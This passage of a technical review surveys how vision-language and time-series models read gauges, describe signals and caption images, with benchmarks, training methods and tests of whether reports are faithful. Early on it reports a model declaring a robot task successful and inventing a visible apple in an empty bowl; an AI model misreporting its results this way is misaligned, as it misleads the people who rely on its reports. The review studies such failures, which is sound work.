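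Explanations of failure have been tested much less. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that many systems now explain a failure or suggest a correction, but nobody has validated these outputs across independent sources. An explanation that starts from the wrong verdict is bound to mislead. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma reported success and wrote in its own check that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, although the bowl was empty. Finer categories would not have prevented this invented observation.

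### Touch, force and sound

There is little direct evidence about how well models describe touch, force or material in words. Four of the sources in FailBench had recorded force, torque or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only the pictures and the instruction, because developers normally use such models that way. The benchmark therefore measures how well models infer contact from pictures, not how well they report it from a force sensor.

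Deciding what caused an error requires knowing what input the model received. A peg pressing against the edge of a hole with 2 newtons of force may look the same as one pressing with 20. If a model with only a camera calls both "in contact", its input didn't show the difference, so the error isn't language-shaped. If the model also received the force reading and still wrote "in contact" both times, the word might be the cause.

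Safety tests check indirectly whether models can judge weight and material. Graesser and Xu tested whether their model pointed only to objects a robot was allowed to handle under rules such as "don't handle liquids" and "don't pick up objects heavier than 20kg". It followed such rules better than its predecessor. But a model could pass this test without being able to tell a 5 kg object from a 15 kg one, since both are under the limit.

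Tests with sound give a clearer idea of what might happen with other sensors. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic recordings in which the words contradict the voice. In one, a young adult's voice says, "I am an elderly adult." Twelve models answered questions about features such as age, pitch and the number of speakers. Their answers matched the sound only 6 to 31% of the time and matched the words 64% of the time.

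Probes showed that some of the information was lost in the audio encoders, which had been trained to recognise speech. Their later layers suppressed pitch and volume as the representation came to match the words. Where the information survived into the language model, probes could read it, but the answers still followed the words. This is some of the most direct evidence that training a model to produce words can remove information about a continuous physical quantity. It also suggests a risk for machine monitoring, because training an encoder to transcribe speech does little to preserve the pitch of a worn bearing. That risk is an inference, since the recordings were all of voices.

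### Reading a still instrument

There is much more evidence on instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* introduced MeasureBench, which has 2,442 questions about pictures of 26 types of instrument, including pressure gauges, rulers and clocks. An answer counts as right if the number falls within an accepted interval and the unit is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models tested in 2025, read the instrument correctly in 30.2% of the real photographs.

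| Gemini 2.5 Pro on real photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unit | 96.2% |
| Number | 30.7% |
| Digital displays (number and unit) | 80.2% |
| Dials (number and unit) | 31.5% |
| Linear scales, such as rulers (number and unit) | 21.9% |
| Instruments that combine several displays (number and unit) | 3.8% |

The high score on units shows that the model usually recognised what the instrument measured. The score on digital displays shows that it could often read and write numbers correctly when they were shown as digits. So the model had the words and digits it needed, but lacked a reliable way to turn the position of a needle or mark into a number.

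The models' explanations fit this. They often described the right procedure but placed the needle one small division too far left or right, or miscounted the divisions between two printed numbers. Detailed instructions for reading each type of instrument raised Gemini's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Naming the instrument in the question or asking for the most precise answer possible didn't consistently help. Allowing more reasoning made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

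Two patterns in the wrong answers do suggest that the models' earlier training influenced them. In the first, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock photographs, although the researchers had excluded clocks showing that time. Adverts usually show clocks at 10:10, so this is another case of an expectation overriding the picture. A version with 7 billion parameters gave that answer for 24% of the photographs, although its vision encoder was the same size. After training on artificial clocks with evenly spread times, the smaller model did so for only 3%. The expectation probably came from the training examples, whether text or pictures.

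The other pattern is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers clustered at multiples of ten, while the true readings were spread fairly evenly. The paper attributes this to the language model's prior, which is plausible because round numbers are common in text. But many dials are also printed with multiples of ten, so a model that couldn't tell exactly where the needle pointed might give the nearest printed number. A dial with numbers at 15, 30 and 45 would separate the two explanations. If the answers still clustered at 10, 20 and 30, the clustering would have to come from the model.

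### Instruments in factories, and later models

Photographs from working sites are harder still. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks from industrial monitoring. The best model gave the right number and unit for only 25.7% of the readable instruments, even when scored on the best of five runs.

People had labelled the pictures by what made them hard to read. Of the wrong readings, 20.7% came from pictures taken at an awkward angle, 18.3% from pictures where something partly covered the instrument, 11.6% from pictures with problems such as haze or reflections, and 37.1% from pictures with several problems at once. None of these problems is linguistic. But the percentages don't prove that the problems caused the errors, because a problem that affects many pictures will appear in many wrong answers even if it didn't cause them. Comparing accuracy with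 and without each problem would be more informative.

When Shen and colleagues asked models to read oil-level gauges, some answered with letters or words such as "M" and "STOP" instead of a level. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models relied on text that happened to be in the picture. This is an effect of language on a physical report, but not of a coarse category, since no range of oil levels corresponds to "STOP". Models also often gave confident readings when the needle or the scale wasn't visible.

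Google DeepMind's later results are much better. On the company's own instrument-reading test, Graesser and Xu report 23% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 86% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which reached 93% when it could zoom in, mark points on the instrument and run code to calculate proportions. The tests contain different pictures, so the 93% isn't directly comparable with the 30.2% on MeasureBench or the 25.7% on InSituMeasure.

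Zooming and calculating raised the same model's accuracy from 86% to 93%, halving its errors without giving it any new words for what it saw. This supports the view that the main problems were finding the needle and working out its position on the scale. By July 2026, Hansen and Xu had extended the company's tests to ten kinds of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers, and their new model was again the most accurate of those they compared.

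### Following a moving needle

*Lost in Motion* tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 54 videos of a dial, a linear scale and a Vernier scale (with a second, sliding scale for finer readings). A machine moved each indicator at a fixed speed, so the correct readings formed straight lines, with one change of direction in some videos. To pass, a model's average error had to be at most 5% of the range, and its readings had to correlate with the true values at 0.95 or higher.

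Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only on the linear gauge when it was opening or closing. In one test repeated ten times, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 14.15% and a correlation of 0.606. On a pressure gauge that runs from 0 to 10 bar, an error of 14% of the range is 1.4 bar. The models read the digital clock in the corner of the videos almost perfectly, so they could read the time and write numbers.

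Some models started from the wrong value, and some followed the needle at the wrong speed. Others gave the same reading the whole time the needle moved. In the "staircase" error, a model repeated one value for several frames and then jumped to another. This looks like a category effect, because the model reported different positions as the same and then exaggerated a small change.

The researchers attribute the steps to a failure to follow movement over time. They suggest that the models read the needle in a few frames of the video and repeat each reading until the next. The models received five frames a second, and the needle was in a different position in each, so the frame rate alone doesn't explain the steps.

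Playing the same movement at two speeds could distinguish snapshots from categories. If the model updates its reading at fixed intervals, doubling the speed should make each jump about twice as large. If it sorts positions into fixed groups, such as the spaces between printed numbers, the jumps should happen at the same positions at any speed. The videos already include different speeds, so this might need only a new analysis. Until someone runs that analysis, the staircases are weak evidence for language-shaped errors.

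### Describing a series of readings

A monitor usually has the readings as numbers, so it doesn't have to find a needle on a gauge. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs describe series of readings. It gave the models the numbers, a line plot and background such as the units, then compared their descriptions with 1,746 that people had rewritten and checked. The data covered 11 subjects, including air quality, crime and retail sales.

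A stated average, minimum or maximum counted as right if it was within 5% of the true value. GPT-4o was right on 99.8% of the maximums it stated and 92.1% of the averages. The open model QwenVL was right on only 49.6% of averages, but this rose to 98.5% when it wrote a program to do the calculation. Its errors were therefore mostly arithmetic, since a program would not have helped a model that lacked the words or digits to state an average.

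Removing the plots barely changed most models' descriptions, and printing the values on the plot helped much more than the curve itself. The models' attention also went mainly to the titles and axis labels. When they had to choose the plot that matched a series and its description, all the models scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues had made this test harder by removing the questions that one model could answer, but people answered the remaining ones almost perfectly.

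Models also had trouble finding the value at a given time, an error much like misplacing a needle. On long series they were right about 20 to 35% of the time, close to guessing, and most did worse the further the time was from the start. On short series of six values, they were right about 50 to 57% of the time.

The numerical scores cover averages and extremes but not the words that matter most for monitoring, so they don't test whether "stable" is a fair description of a slow rise. Leaving out a statistic doesn't lower these scores either. A separate score measures how many of the numbers in the human description also appear in the model's, and GPT-4o scored 0.739 out of 1.

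### A bearing that warms by half a degree a day

Suppose a pump bearing that runs at 60°C starts to wear, and its temperature rises by 0.5°C a day. A monitor reports "normal" below the alarm limit of 80°C and "high" at or above it.

| Day | Temperature | Daily word | Number with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0°C | Normal | 60.0°C |
| 10 | 65.0°C | Normal | 65.0°C, rising 0.5°C a day, 30 days to the limit |
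| 20 | 70.0°C | Normal | 70.0°C, rising 0.5°C a day, 20 days to the limit |
| 39 | 79.5°C | Normal | 79.5°C, rising 0.5°C a day, 1 day to the limit |
| 40 | 80.0°C | High | 80.0°C, at the limit |

The monitor reported "normal" 40 times and then sent an alarm. The temperature rose by half a degree between each report and the next, but only the last rise changed the report. "Normal" was true each time, and it was enough for an operator who only had to decide whether to stop the pump that day. For someone who needed to order a new bearing, it was a misreport. The example meets all three conditions for a language-shaped error, but only because the monitor follows a fixed rule about words. It doesn't show how often real models behave this way.

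A single number isn't enough either, because 65°C is a perfectly ordinary temperature for this bearing. The warning comes from comparing days. Real readings also vary, say with a standard deviation *σ* of 1°C from day to day. If an engineer fits a straight line to *n* daily readings, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

With ten readings, the uncertainty in the slope is 0.11°C a day, so a true rise of 0.5°C a day stands out clearly. The engineer would estimate that the limit was about a month away, or roughly three to eight weeks allowing for that uncertainty. A language model could report this in one sentence if a simple program fitted the line.

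However, the number has to be precise enough. At 60°C, the 5% margin in CaTS-Bench is 3°C, or six days of warming. A model that rounded to the nearest ten, as in the MeasureBench results, would report 60°C until day 9, 70°C from day 10 and 80°C from day 30. This would hide the steady rise and set off the alarm ten days early. A pull towards the usual temperature would also make the rise look smaller. With the weights from the earlier motor example, a rise of 0.5°C a day would be reported as 0.32°C a day.

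All this assumes a sensor that supplies the temperature as a number. Suppose instead that a VLM reads a 0 to 100°C dial through a camera, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 14 degrees, similar in size to Gemini 3 Flash's errors on the moving gauge. After ten days, the standard error of the slope would be about 1.5°C a day, three times the actual rise. The rise would not reach twice its standard error until there were 34 daily readings, when the bearing would be at 76.5°C. Replacing "normal" with a number would give the engineer only a week's extra warning.

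Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the errors are independent and cancel out over time. The flat lines and staircases in *Lost in Motion* suggest that the errors may not cancel out. A model that kept reading the dial as 60°C would miss the wear as completely as one that kept answering "normal", and fitting a line to its readings would not help.

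## Training models to report fine distinctions

The remedy depends on where the model loses the detail. If the language model receives a detail but doesn't use it, training it to use that detail may help. If the precision is lost when the model writes digits, the model needs another way to produce numbers. Researchers have mostly tried forms of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

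### New names or direct comparison

When a model lacks a name for a shape, the simplest remedy is to teach it one. Shahgir and colleagues named ten squiggles using ordinary words ("cup", "brick"), people's names ("John", "Mary") or random strings ("0QK2Z2"). They then trained two small models to answer questions such as "What is this shape called?" Each training picture showed at most two squiggles, so the training never included the matching test itself.

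In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same two models to match squiggles without teaching them any names. The models practised on 1,000 computer-generated pairs of pictures, and the researchers then tested them on new squiggles.

| Training | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings as names | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
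| Ordinary words as names | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| Practice in matching | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Even meaningless names helped a great deal. After learning to call one squiggle a brick, Qwen described the reference shape as a stack of bricks and chose the other stack of bricks. The best kind of name differed between the models, and nobody has explained why. Representation matching also improved after the models learned names, so the training may have sharpened their representations as well as given them labels to compare.

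Names can help only with the shapes that have them, so an eleventh squiggle would need its own name and training examples. But training on matching carried over to new shapes, including mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Qwen's accuracy on small mazes rose from about 35% to 99%.

Training models to report fine distinctions matters most where no vocabulary exists for them. Suppose an engineer photographs a crack in a pump housing every month. No word describes the crack's exact outline, and nobody could name every outline it might grow into. A model that had learned to compare outlines could still notice that the crack had changed. Similarly, a model that could compare needle positions on a 10-bar pressure gauge would not need 101 names to tell apart readings a tenth of a bar apart.

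Shahgir and colleagues think the model was not making up its own private names for the mazes. When they used the logit lens on the squiggles, the decoded words differed less between shapes after matching practice than after learning ordinary names, although accuracy was higher after matching practice. This evidence is indirect, since the logit lens can't show labels that aren't in the vocabulary, but together with the maze results it makes private names unlikely.

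Qwen's accuracy fell to 61% on the most complex squiggles and 63% on the most complex mazes. Results on photographs were weaker still. The accuracy of its direct answers rose from 36.6% to 52.3% for nameable points on objects, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% for unnameable points, which is below the 42.2% the untrained model reached by reasoning step by step. If the practice had taught a general ability to compare things without words, accuracy on unnameable points should have risen at least as much as on nameable ones. The results on faces fit that explanation better, since accuracy rose by 19 points for strangers and 13 for celebrities, although it had less room to rise for celebrities.

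Matching shapes is also a different task from reporting on them. In the closest test of reporting, Qwen had to describe in its own words a small change between two simple computer-generated scenes. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 10. The average rose modestly after training, from 4.5 to 5.1, even though the training contained no descriptions.

### Measurements without digit tokens

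A growing crack eventually has to be measured, and a model that writes the measurement digit by digit can introduce new errors. In *Beyond Discrete Tokens*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe HAD-VLM, a model that writes ordinary text but produces measurements as continuous numbers. They tested it on heart ultrasounds, where doctors measure a wall or chamber by marking its two ends.

HAD-VLM represents each measurement as five numbers:

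$$x = (u_s, v_s, u_e, v_e, m)$$

The first four numbers are the coordinates of the start and end of the measurement line, and *m* is its length. When the model writes an opening square bracket, it stops choosing tokens and switches to diffusion. It starts from five random numbers and removes the noise in four steps, guided by the picture, the question and the text so far. During training, the researchers add noise to correct measurements so that the model learns to remove it.

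The program checks *m* against the length implied by the coordinates. If the two are close enough, it averages them, and otherwise it keeps *m*. The program repeats the whole process 20 times, puts the median length into the sentence and lets the model continue writing.

The table gives the average errors in millimetres. The "digit tokens" model used the same kind of language model as HAD-VLM but wrote its measurements as text. The "plain regression" model used a small added network to calculate the length directly, without diffusion.

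| Measurement | Digit tokens | Plain regression | HAD-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall between the ventricles | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Left ventricle, relaxed | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.77 |
| Left ventricle, contracted | 3.88 | 3.42 | 3.05 |
| Back wall of the left ventricle | 1.86 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

HAD-VLM's errors were 21.4 to 37.6% smaller than the digit-token model's. They were about as large as the differences between experts' measurements in a separate study (1.16 to 3.60 mm), but the two studies used different pictures, so this doesn't show that the model measures as well as an expert.

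Plain regression achieved 55 to 89% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from abandoning digits, not from diffusion. Without the 20 repetitions and the length check, HAD-VLM did worse than plain regression on three of the four measurements. A developer with limited computing power might reasonably choose the simpler method.

The digit-token model also made some very large errors. For the back wall, its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 8.43 mm, compared with 1.54 mm for HAD-VLM. A single answer that was off by about 28 cm, for a wall roughly a centimetre thick, would be enough to explain the higher figure. X-rays of the neck showed the same pattern, with the average error falling from 11.4 to 6.7 pixels and the standard deviation of the errors falling from 93.9 to 5.7. Occasional wrong digits in high place values, such as the hundreds, would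 produce this pattern, but Huang and colleagues don't list the individual errors.

Changing the output wasn't enough, because the measurement also depends on how well the model represents where the heart wall is. HAD-VLM's language model receives two summaries of the picture from CLIP's encoder instead of a list of numbers for every patch. The researchers adapted the encoder to ultrasound by training a few extra inputs to it. Without that adaptation, the error for the relaxed ventricle rose from 2.77 to 5.07 mm, which is worse than the digit-token model's.

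The method needs training examples with both ends of the length marked, and Huang and colleagues had 40,690 of them. It handles only straight-line lengths. In some pictures the model predicted nearly the right length but drew the line in the wrong place, so a doctor would have to check both the line and the number.

### Signals: computed facts and reconstruction

When a model misses fine distinctions in signals, the training descriptions are often the cause. Developers commonly have a large language model describe thousands of time series and then train another model on those descriptions. If the first model describes a slow rise as "stable", the second learns to do the same.

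Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, divided the work differently. Ordinary code calculated statistics for each series, from a library of 169, and a language model only put them into words. They used the results to train CGTime, a model with 4 billion parameters. CGTime then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For most statistics, an answer with error *e* scored

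$$\exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *σ* sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. Unlike the standard loss on digit tokens, this gives a near miss most of the credit. In one example from the tests, the model gave the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) as 8.0 when it was 7.54. An error of 6% earned 0.83 points out of 1. On the same scale, an error of 25% would earn only 0.04.

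To test whether the computed facts mattered, Feng and colleagues trained another version on statistics that GPT-5-nano had estimated by reading the series. That version averaged 0.162 on questions about statistics, compared with 0.269 for the version trained on computed facts. The two versions didn't practise on exactly the same examples during reinforcement learning, but the gap is large enough that the source of the labels is the most likely cause.

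Although CGTime is meant to get facts right, it scored only 0.137 on questions about simple levels, such as the minimum or the median, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.590. GPT-5.4-nano received the values as text and could look them up, but CGTime had to recover them from a compressed representation. CGTime outscored GPT-5.4-nano on questions about patterns over time (0.359 to 0.154) and about relations between several series (0.283 to 0.203). For the pump bearing, CGTime might therefore describe the pattern well but get the temperature wrong.

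The code computes the facts only for training, so CGTime has to estimate them when it writes a report. For a monitor, it seems simpler to run the code every day and give the results to the language model. The method makes more sense for patterns that nobody has thought to write a program for, but those patterns have no computed labels.

Even with correct descriptions, a model can learn to write plausible text without paying much attention to the signal. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSense*, addressed this by making the model redraw its input. During training, a small network had to reconstruct the signal *X* from the language model's final representations, and the training loss included

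$$\lVert \hat X - X\rVert^2 + \lVert F(\hat X) - F(X)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat X$ is the reconstruction and *F* is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. If a bearing rises steadily and another rises with a brief spike, both might have the caption "rising", but the model can no longer represent them identically without increasing this loss.

The second term is supposed to make the model preserve rapid changes, but as written, it equals the first term multiplied by the length of the series (by Parseval's theorem). Adding it improved the results. Unless the team's code differs from the formula, this is probably because it gave reconstruction more weight relative to text.

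The next table shows the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model with and without reconstruction.

| Task | With reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trend, one series | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Highest or lowest point, one series | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Spikes, one series | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Points where the pattern changes, several series | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Anomalies that break a stated rule | 0.82 | 0.51 |

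Text alone taught the model overall trends, which a single word can describe. Without reconstruction, it often missed brief or local events. This fits the idea that training on words preserves mainly what the words mention, but "spike" is also an ordinary word, so missing vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

The gains may also be narrower than they look, because the same program generated the signals for training and for the main benchmark. On two outside sets of questions about features missing from the training data, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 to 0.72, and a 7-billion-parameter version scored only 0.17 to 0.32. Similarly, CGTime's accuracy on an outside set of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions was 43.7% when its final training used only the computed statistics, compared with 65.0% when that training included questions of that kind.

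### Rewarding captions that identify their source

Reconstruction affects what a model represents, but it doesn't reward the model for reporting fine distinctions. One way to do so is to reward reports that a reader could use to pick out the right signal from several similar ones.

*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM in this way. The VLM describes an image of a line chart. A separate language model, which stays unchanged, reads the description and the raw values of four series and tries to pick the one described. It does this four times, with the correct series in a different position each time, and the VLM's reward is proportional to the number of correct picks. The VLM writes several descriptions of each chart, and training favours those that score above the average of the others.

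The three wrong series are real ones with the same length and nearly the same mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum as the correct one. Suppose one bearing warms steadily from 60 to 70°C while another cools steadily from 70 to 60°C. The description "averages 65°C and ranges from 60 to 70°C" fits both, so it scores no better than guessing, whereas "rises steadily" fits only the first.

On one benchmark, other language models picked the right series 55.0% of the time using captions from the untrained 3-billion-parameter VLM, and 60.5% of the time using captions from a 72-billion-parameter VLM. After the training, the small VLM outperformed the large one. Training the small VLM to imitate the large one's captions worked less well. On another benchmark, imitation made it harder to identify the caption that belonged to a series than before any training.

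The choice of wrong answers determines which distinctions the model learns to report. In the bearing example, the two bearings cover the same temperature range, so "rises steadily" would earn the full reward without giving any temperatures, which an engineer still needs. Including wrong answers whose series have the same shape at different temperatures would reward the model for stating the temperature.

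A similar idea works for pictures. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) points out that "a lamp on a table" fits many images, but mentioning the lamp's urn-shaped ceramic base helps identify the right one. Its training objective favours captions that make their image easier to identify. One comparison method in *Re³Cap* (2026) uses the caption to search a collection of images and rewards the caption if the results resemble the original. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) has a "listener" network choose the right image from a set. If the listener learns along with the captioner, the two might develop a code that nobody else can read. LineupRL avoids that risk by keeping its reader unchanged.

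*CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption if a language model that can't see the picture can use the caption to answer questions about the picture. For example, "red frisbee" is enough to answer "What color is the frisbee?" The reward therefore favors only the distinctions that the questions test. "Red" would get full marks whether the frisbee was scarlet or brick red, so the reward wouldn't train the captioning model to say which.

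None of these rewards guarantees that everything in a caption is true. An invented detail can lose LineupRL's reward if it leads the reader to the wrong series, but it may not affect the reward if it fits none of the candidates. *CCCaption* (2026) therefore scores correctness separately from completeness. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model lists differences between the new caption and a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro, and checks each one against the image. This should catch more false details, but the judge can't reward a caption for reporting a fine distinction that the judge itself fails to detect.

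A model may also use finer words less consistently, as Qwen2.5 did with colour names. Training rewards each caption separately, so a model could give one colour different names in two reports and be rewarded both times. Someone comparing the reports might think the colour had changed. Rewarding the model for giving the same description to two photographs of the same object might help.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

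Another way to direct a model's attention to a detail is to train it on pairs that differ in only one respect. The difference is usually in the caption. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) had a VLM write plausible but false captions for each image, changing at least one important detail, such as a colour or the number of objects. A model trained on these captions has to learn which ones fit the image.

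A model must not be able to identify the false captions from their wording alone. If "purple" appeared only in false captions, a model could reject them without using the picture. *HNC* (2026) takes each false detail from elsewhere in the same scene and keeps the mix of concepts similar in the true and false captions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had the same problem with signals. When they made wrong answers by shuffling or reversing the correct series, the language model picked the correct series 72.5% of the time without any caption.

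Changing a word in a caption can teach a model only distinctions that words already make. Replacing "red" with "blue" won't help it tell two reds apart, because that requires changing the picture. A developer could draw the same gauge at 6.3 and 6.8 bar, with identical lighting and background, and require the model to read both correctly. Shahgir and colleagues' matching practice was closer to this, because the squiggles differed in shape and the answers didn't depend on the squiggles' names.

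Some signal datasets already have this structure. One of the training sets in *Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real series with an altered version. Both versions have the same question and options but different right answers, so a model can't get both right from the text alone.

### Reasoning without words

Many models write out their reasoning between reading a signal and answering. The written description can omit or misstate something important, and the reasoning that follows builds on the description instead of the signal. Chen and colleagues call this the verbalization bottleneck. Suppose a temperature rises briefly and then falls back, and the model writes that it has risen to a peak. That is true but leaves out the fall, so later steps may treat the rise as permanent and recommend starting the emergency backups.

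They tested for it by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for an immediate answer, then doing the same with reference reasoning prepared for training. By the end of the signal description, answers based on the reference reasoning were more accurate by 22 percentage points on the set of paired series and 17 points on a sleep-stage task, and further reasoning didn't close the gap.

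This shows that poor descriptions do harm, but not that words are too coarse, because the reference reasoning was also in words and worked much better. However, the reference reasoning had an unfair advantage, because a larger model wrote it for these two tasks after being shown the right answers and may have included hints in its descriptions. A model that learned to write better descriptions might not need to avoid words.

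Before writing an answer, Lapras repeats the following step six times: instead of choosing a token, it passes the model's final representation through a small network and feeds the result back in as the next input. To teach the model this process, training also has it reason in writing, and makes its representation at the start of the answer similar whether or not the reasoning was written.

The table shows the average F1 score on five tasks, such as diagnosing heart rhythms and engine faults.

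| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Lapras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS-7B | 63.5 | 57.7 | 68.5 |
| OpenTSLM-1B | 49.4 | 52.9 | 59.3 |
| SLIP-1B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| ITFormer-0.5B | 44.5 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Lapras beat written reasoning by 5 to 11 points in three of the models and made no difference in the smallest. It also generated 7 to 24 times fewer tokens. But the models only had to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as the stages of sleep. The results suggest that avoiding words helps a model pick the right category, but they don't show that it helps a model report a temperature more precisely.

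The drawback is that an engineer has less to check. If a model writes "the temperature has risen and stayed high" before recommending the emergency backups, anyone with the chart can see the mistake. Lapras's intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues turned them into text by taking the most probable word at each step, and in their examples the text was readable and led sensibly to the answer.

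But a few readable examples don't show that the text matches what the model computed. In one case the team analysed, the model spread its probability at each step about as widely as an even choice among 22 tokens, so the most probable word left out most of what the step might have contained. Written reasoning isn't always accurate either, since a model can write one explanation and reach its answer in another way. Researchers could test the decoded text by altering the signal, for example so that the temperature stays high, and checking whether the text and the answer change together.

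## Checking whether a report is faithful

A log entry of "6.8 bar" looks the same whether the model read the gauge's needle or guessed a typical value. To tell which, an evaluator can change the picture and see whether the report changes to match, or compare many reports with the true values. Anyone who can send pictures to a model can run these checks, even on a closed commercial system, whereas examining the model's representations requires internal access.

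### Sweeping across a word boundary

To test for a category effect, an evaluator varies one physical quantity in equal steps and keeps everything else the same. For the gauge, the evaluator could draw the dial repeatedly, moving the needle by 0.2 bar each time, then show the model two drawings at a time and ask which pressure is higher. In some pairs both pressures are "normal", and in others one is "normal" and the other is "high".

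Take an invented example. The model is right on 62% of 200 pairs within a category and on 84% of 200 pairs that cross the boundary. The difference is 22 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{200}}\approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The formula assumes 400 different pairs, though. If the evaluator used only 20 pairs, showed each one 20 times and got nearly the same answer every time, the result would rest on something closer to 20 observations.

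Equal steps in bar may not be equally easy to see, which could also explain the difference without any effect of words. On many dials, a printed number or a change of paint marks the end of the normal range, and a needle next to a mark is easier to place. An evaluator should therefore use a plain dial and measure the steps in a way that doesn't depend on names, such as degrees of rotation. For colours, the evaluator can use steps that are equal under the CIEDE2000 formula and keep lightness constant, because *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports that the formula predicted VLMs' sensitivity less well when lightness varied.

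A stronger safeguard is to move the boundary while keeping the same pictures. Suppose that in half of the trials the evaluator tells the model that "normal" ends at 7 bar, and in the other half that it ends at 6 bar. The results in this table are invented, and the first row repeats those from above.

| Where "normal" ends | Pairs around 6 bar | Pairs around 7 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bar | 62% | 84% |
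| 6 bar | 68% | 78% |

Most of the original 22-point difference came from uneven steps, since crossing a word boundary added only 6 points to either set of pairs, with a standard error of about 3. The pairs around 7 bar stayed easier in the second row, where the two percentages would have changed places if the boundary had caused the whole difference.

This control works only for category boundaries that the prompt can change. A model that learned the border between "blue" and "green" in training may keep it regardless of the prompt, and testing for this requires another language or retraining.

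Earlier trials can also distort a sweep. Ma and colleagues ran each estimation task in three sessions with overlapping ranges, so that the same value was high in one session and low in another. If a model reports a lower number for 6.5 bar in a sweep from 4 to 7 than in a sweep from 6 to 9, the range is affecting its answer. Starting a new conversation for every trial removes that influence.

A sweep of this kind can't detect a constant error. A model that reads every gauge 1 bar too high will still correctly report which of two pressures is higher.

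### Changing or hiding the decisive detail

The grounding score for X-rays measured whether a yes-or-no answer changed with the patient. When the answer is a measurement, the evaluator can also check the size of the change. If editing a photograph moves the needle from 6.3 to 6.8 bar, the reported pressure should rise by 0.5 bar. A smaller average rise across many such edits would suggest a pull towards a typical value. The right average isn't enough by itself, since a model that left half of its reports unchanged and raised the rest by 1 bar would also average 0.5.

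Editing can leave traces that affect a model's report. The evaluator should include some photographs in which the software removes the needle and redraws it in the same place, because the model's reports on those photographs shouldn't change.

A tester can also degrade the detail until it disappears. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* blurred pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and asked three VLMs the same question about each picture at every step. An answer counted as unchanged only if it matched the original at all seven levels. On a yes-or-no question, random guesses would do this less than 1% of the time.

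Averaged over the benchmarks, 32.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers never changed as the images were blurred. The figure was 28.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48.1% for LLaVA-7B. When asked what some cows were eating, the larger Qwen model kept answering "hay", although the correct answer was "grains". As the picture blurred, its explanation shifted from what was visible to what cows usually eat.

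On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right.

RePOPE's figures don't prove that the models had ignored the clear pictures. An answer that never changes is right after the blur if it was right before, so the 93.3% only shows that these answers started out about as accurate as the rest. A model could also inspect every clear picture carefully but answer "no" whenever it can't make anything out. If half of the correct answers are "no", its accuracy would fall to about 50% and about half of its answers would never change, which is close to RePOPE's figures.

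The results show that the models often gave a definite answer when they should have said the picture was unreadable, and blurring is a good test for that. Swapping one detail for another is a better test of whether the model used that detail, because the correct answer changes too. Degrading the picture also has to remove the information being tested. Blurring a plain coloured square hardly alters its colour, so a test of colour reports should turn the picture grey instead.

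### What a successful probe leaves open

When a report fails one of these tests, a probe can help show whether the model had the information. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions about documents and charts, such as whether pale green had the lowest value. They trained linear probes at every layer, and the best probe beat the written answers for every model and task. Fine-tuning selected middle layers improved the answers and narrowed the gap between probe and answers more than fine-tuning all the layers did.

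The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that a small Qwen model had answered wrongly, which probably put the larger Qwen model they tested at a disadvantage. The probes were also trained on 75,000 to 100,000 examples of each task.

Choosing the best layer also biases the measured accuracy upward, though only slightly here, because each task had at least 6,000 test questions. With 200 questions, the accuracy at each layer would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of 60 layers could look several points better by luck. An evaluator with few examples should choose the layer on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

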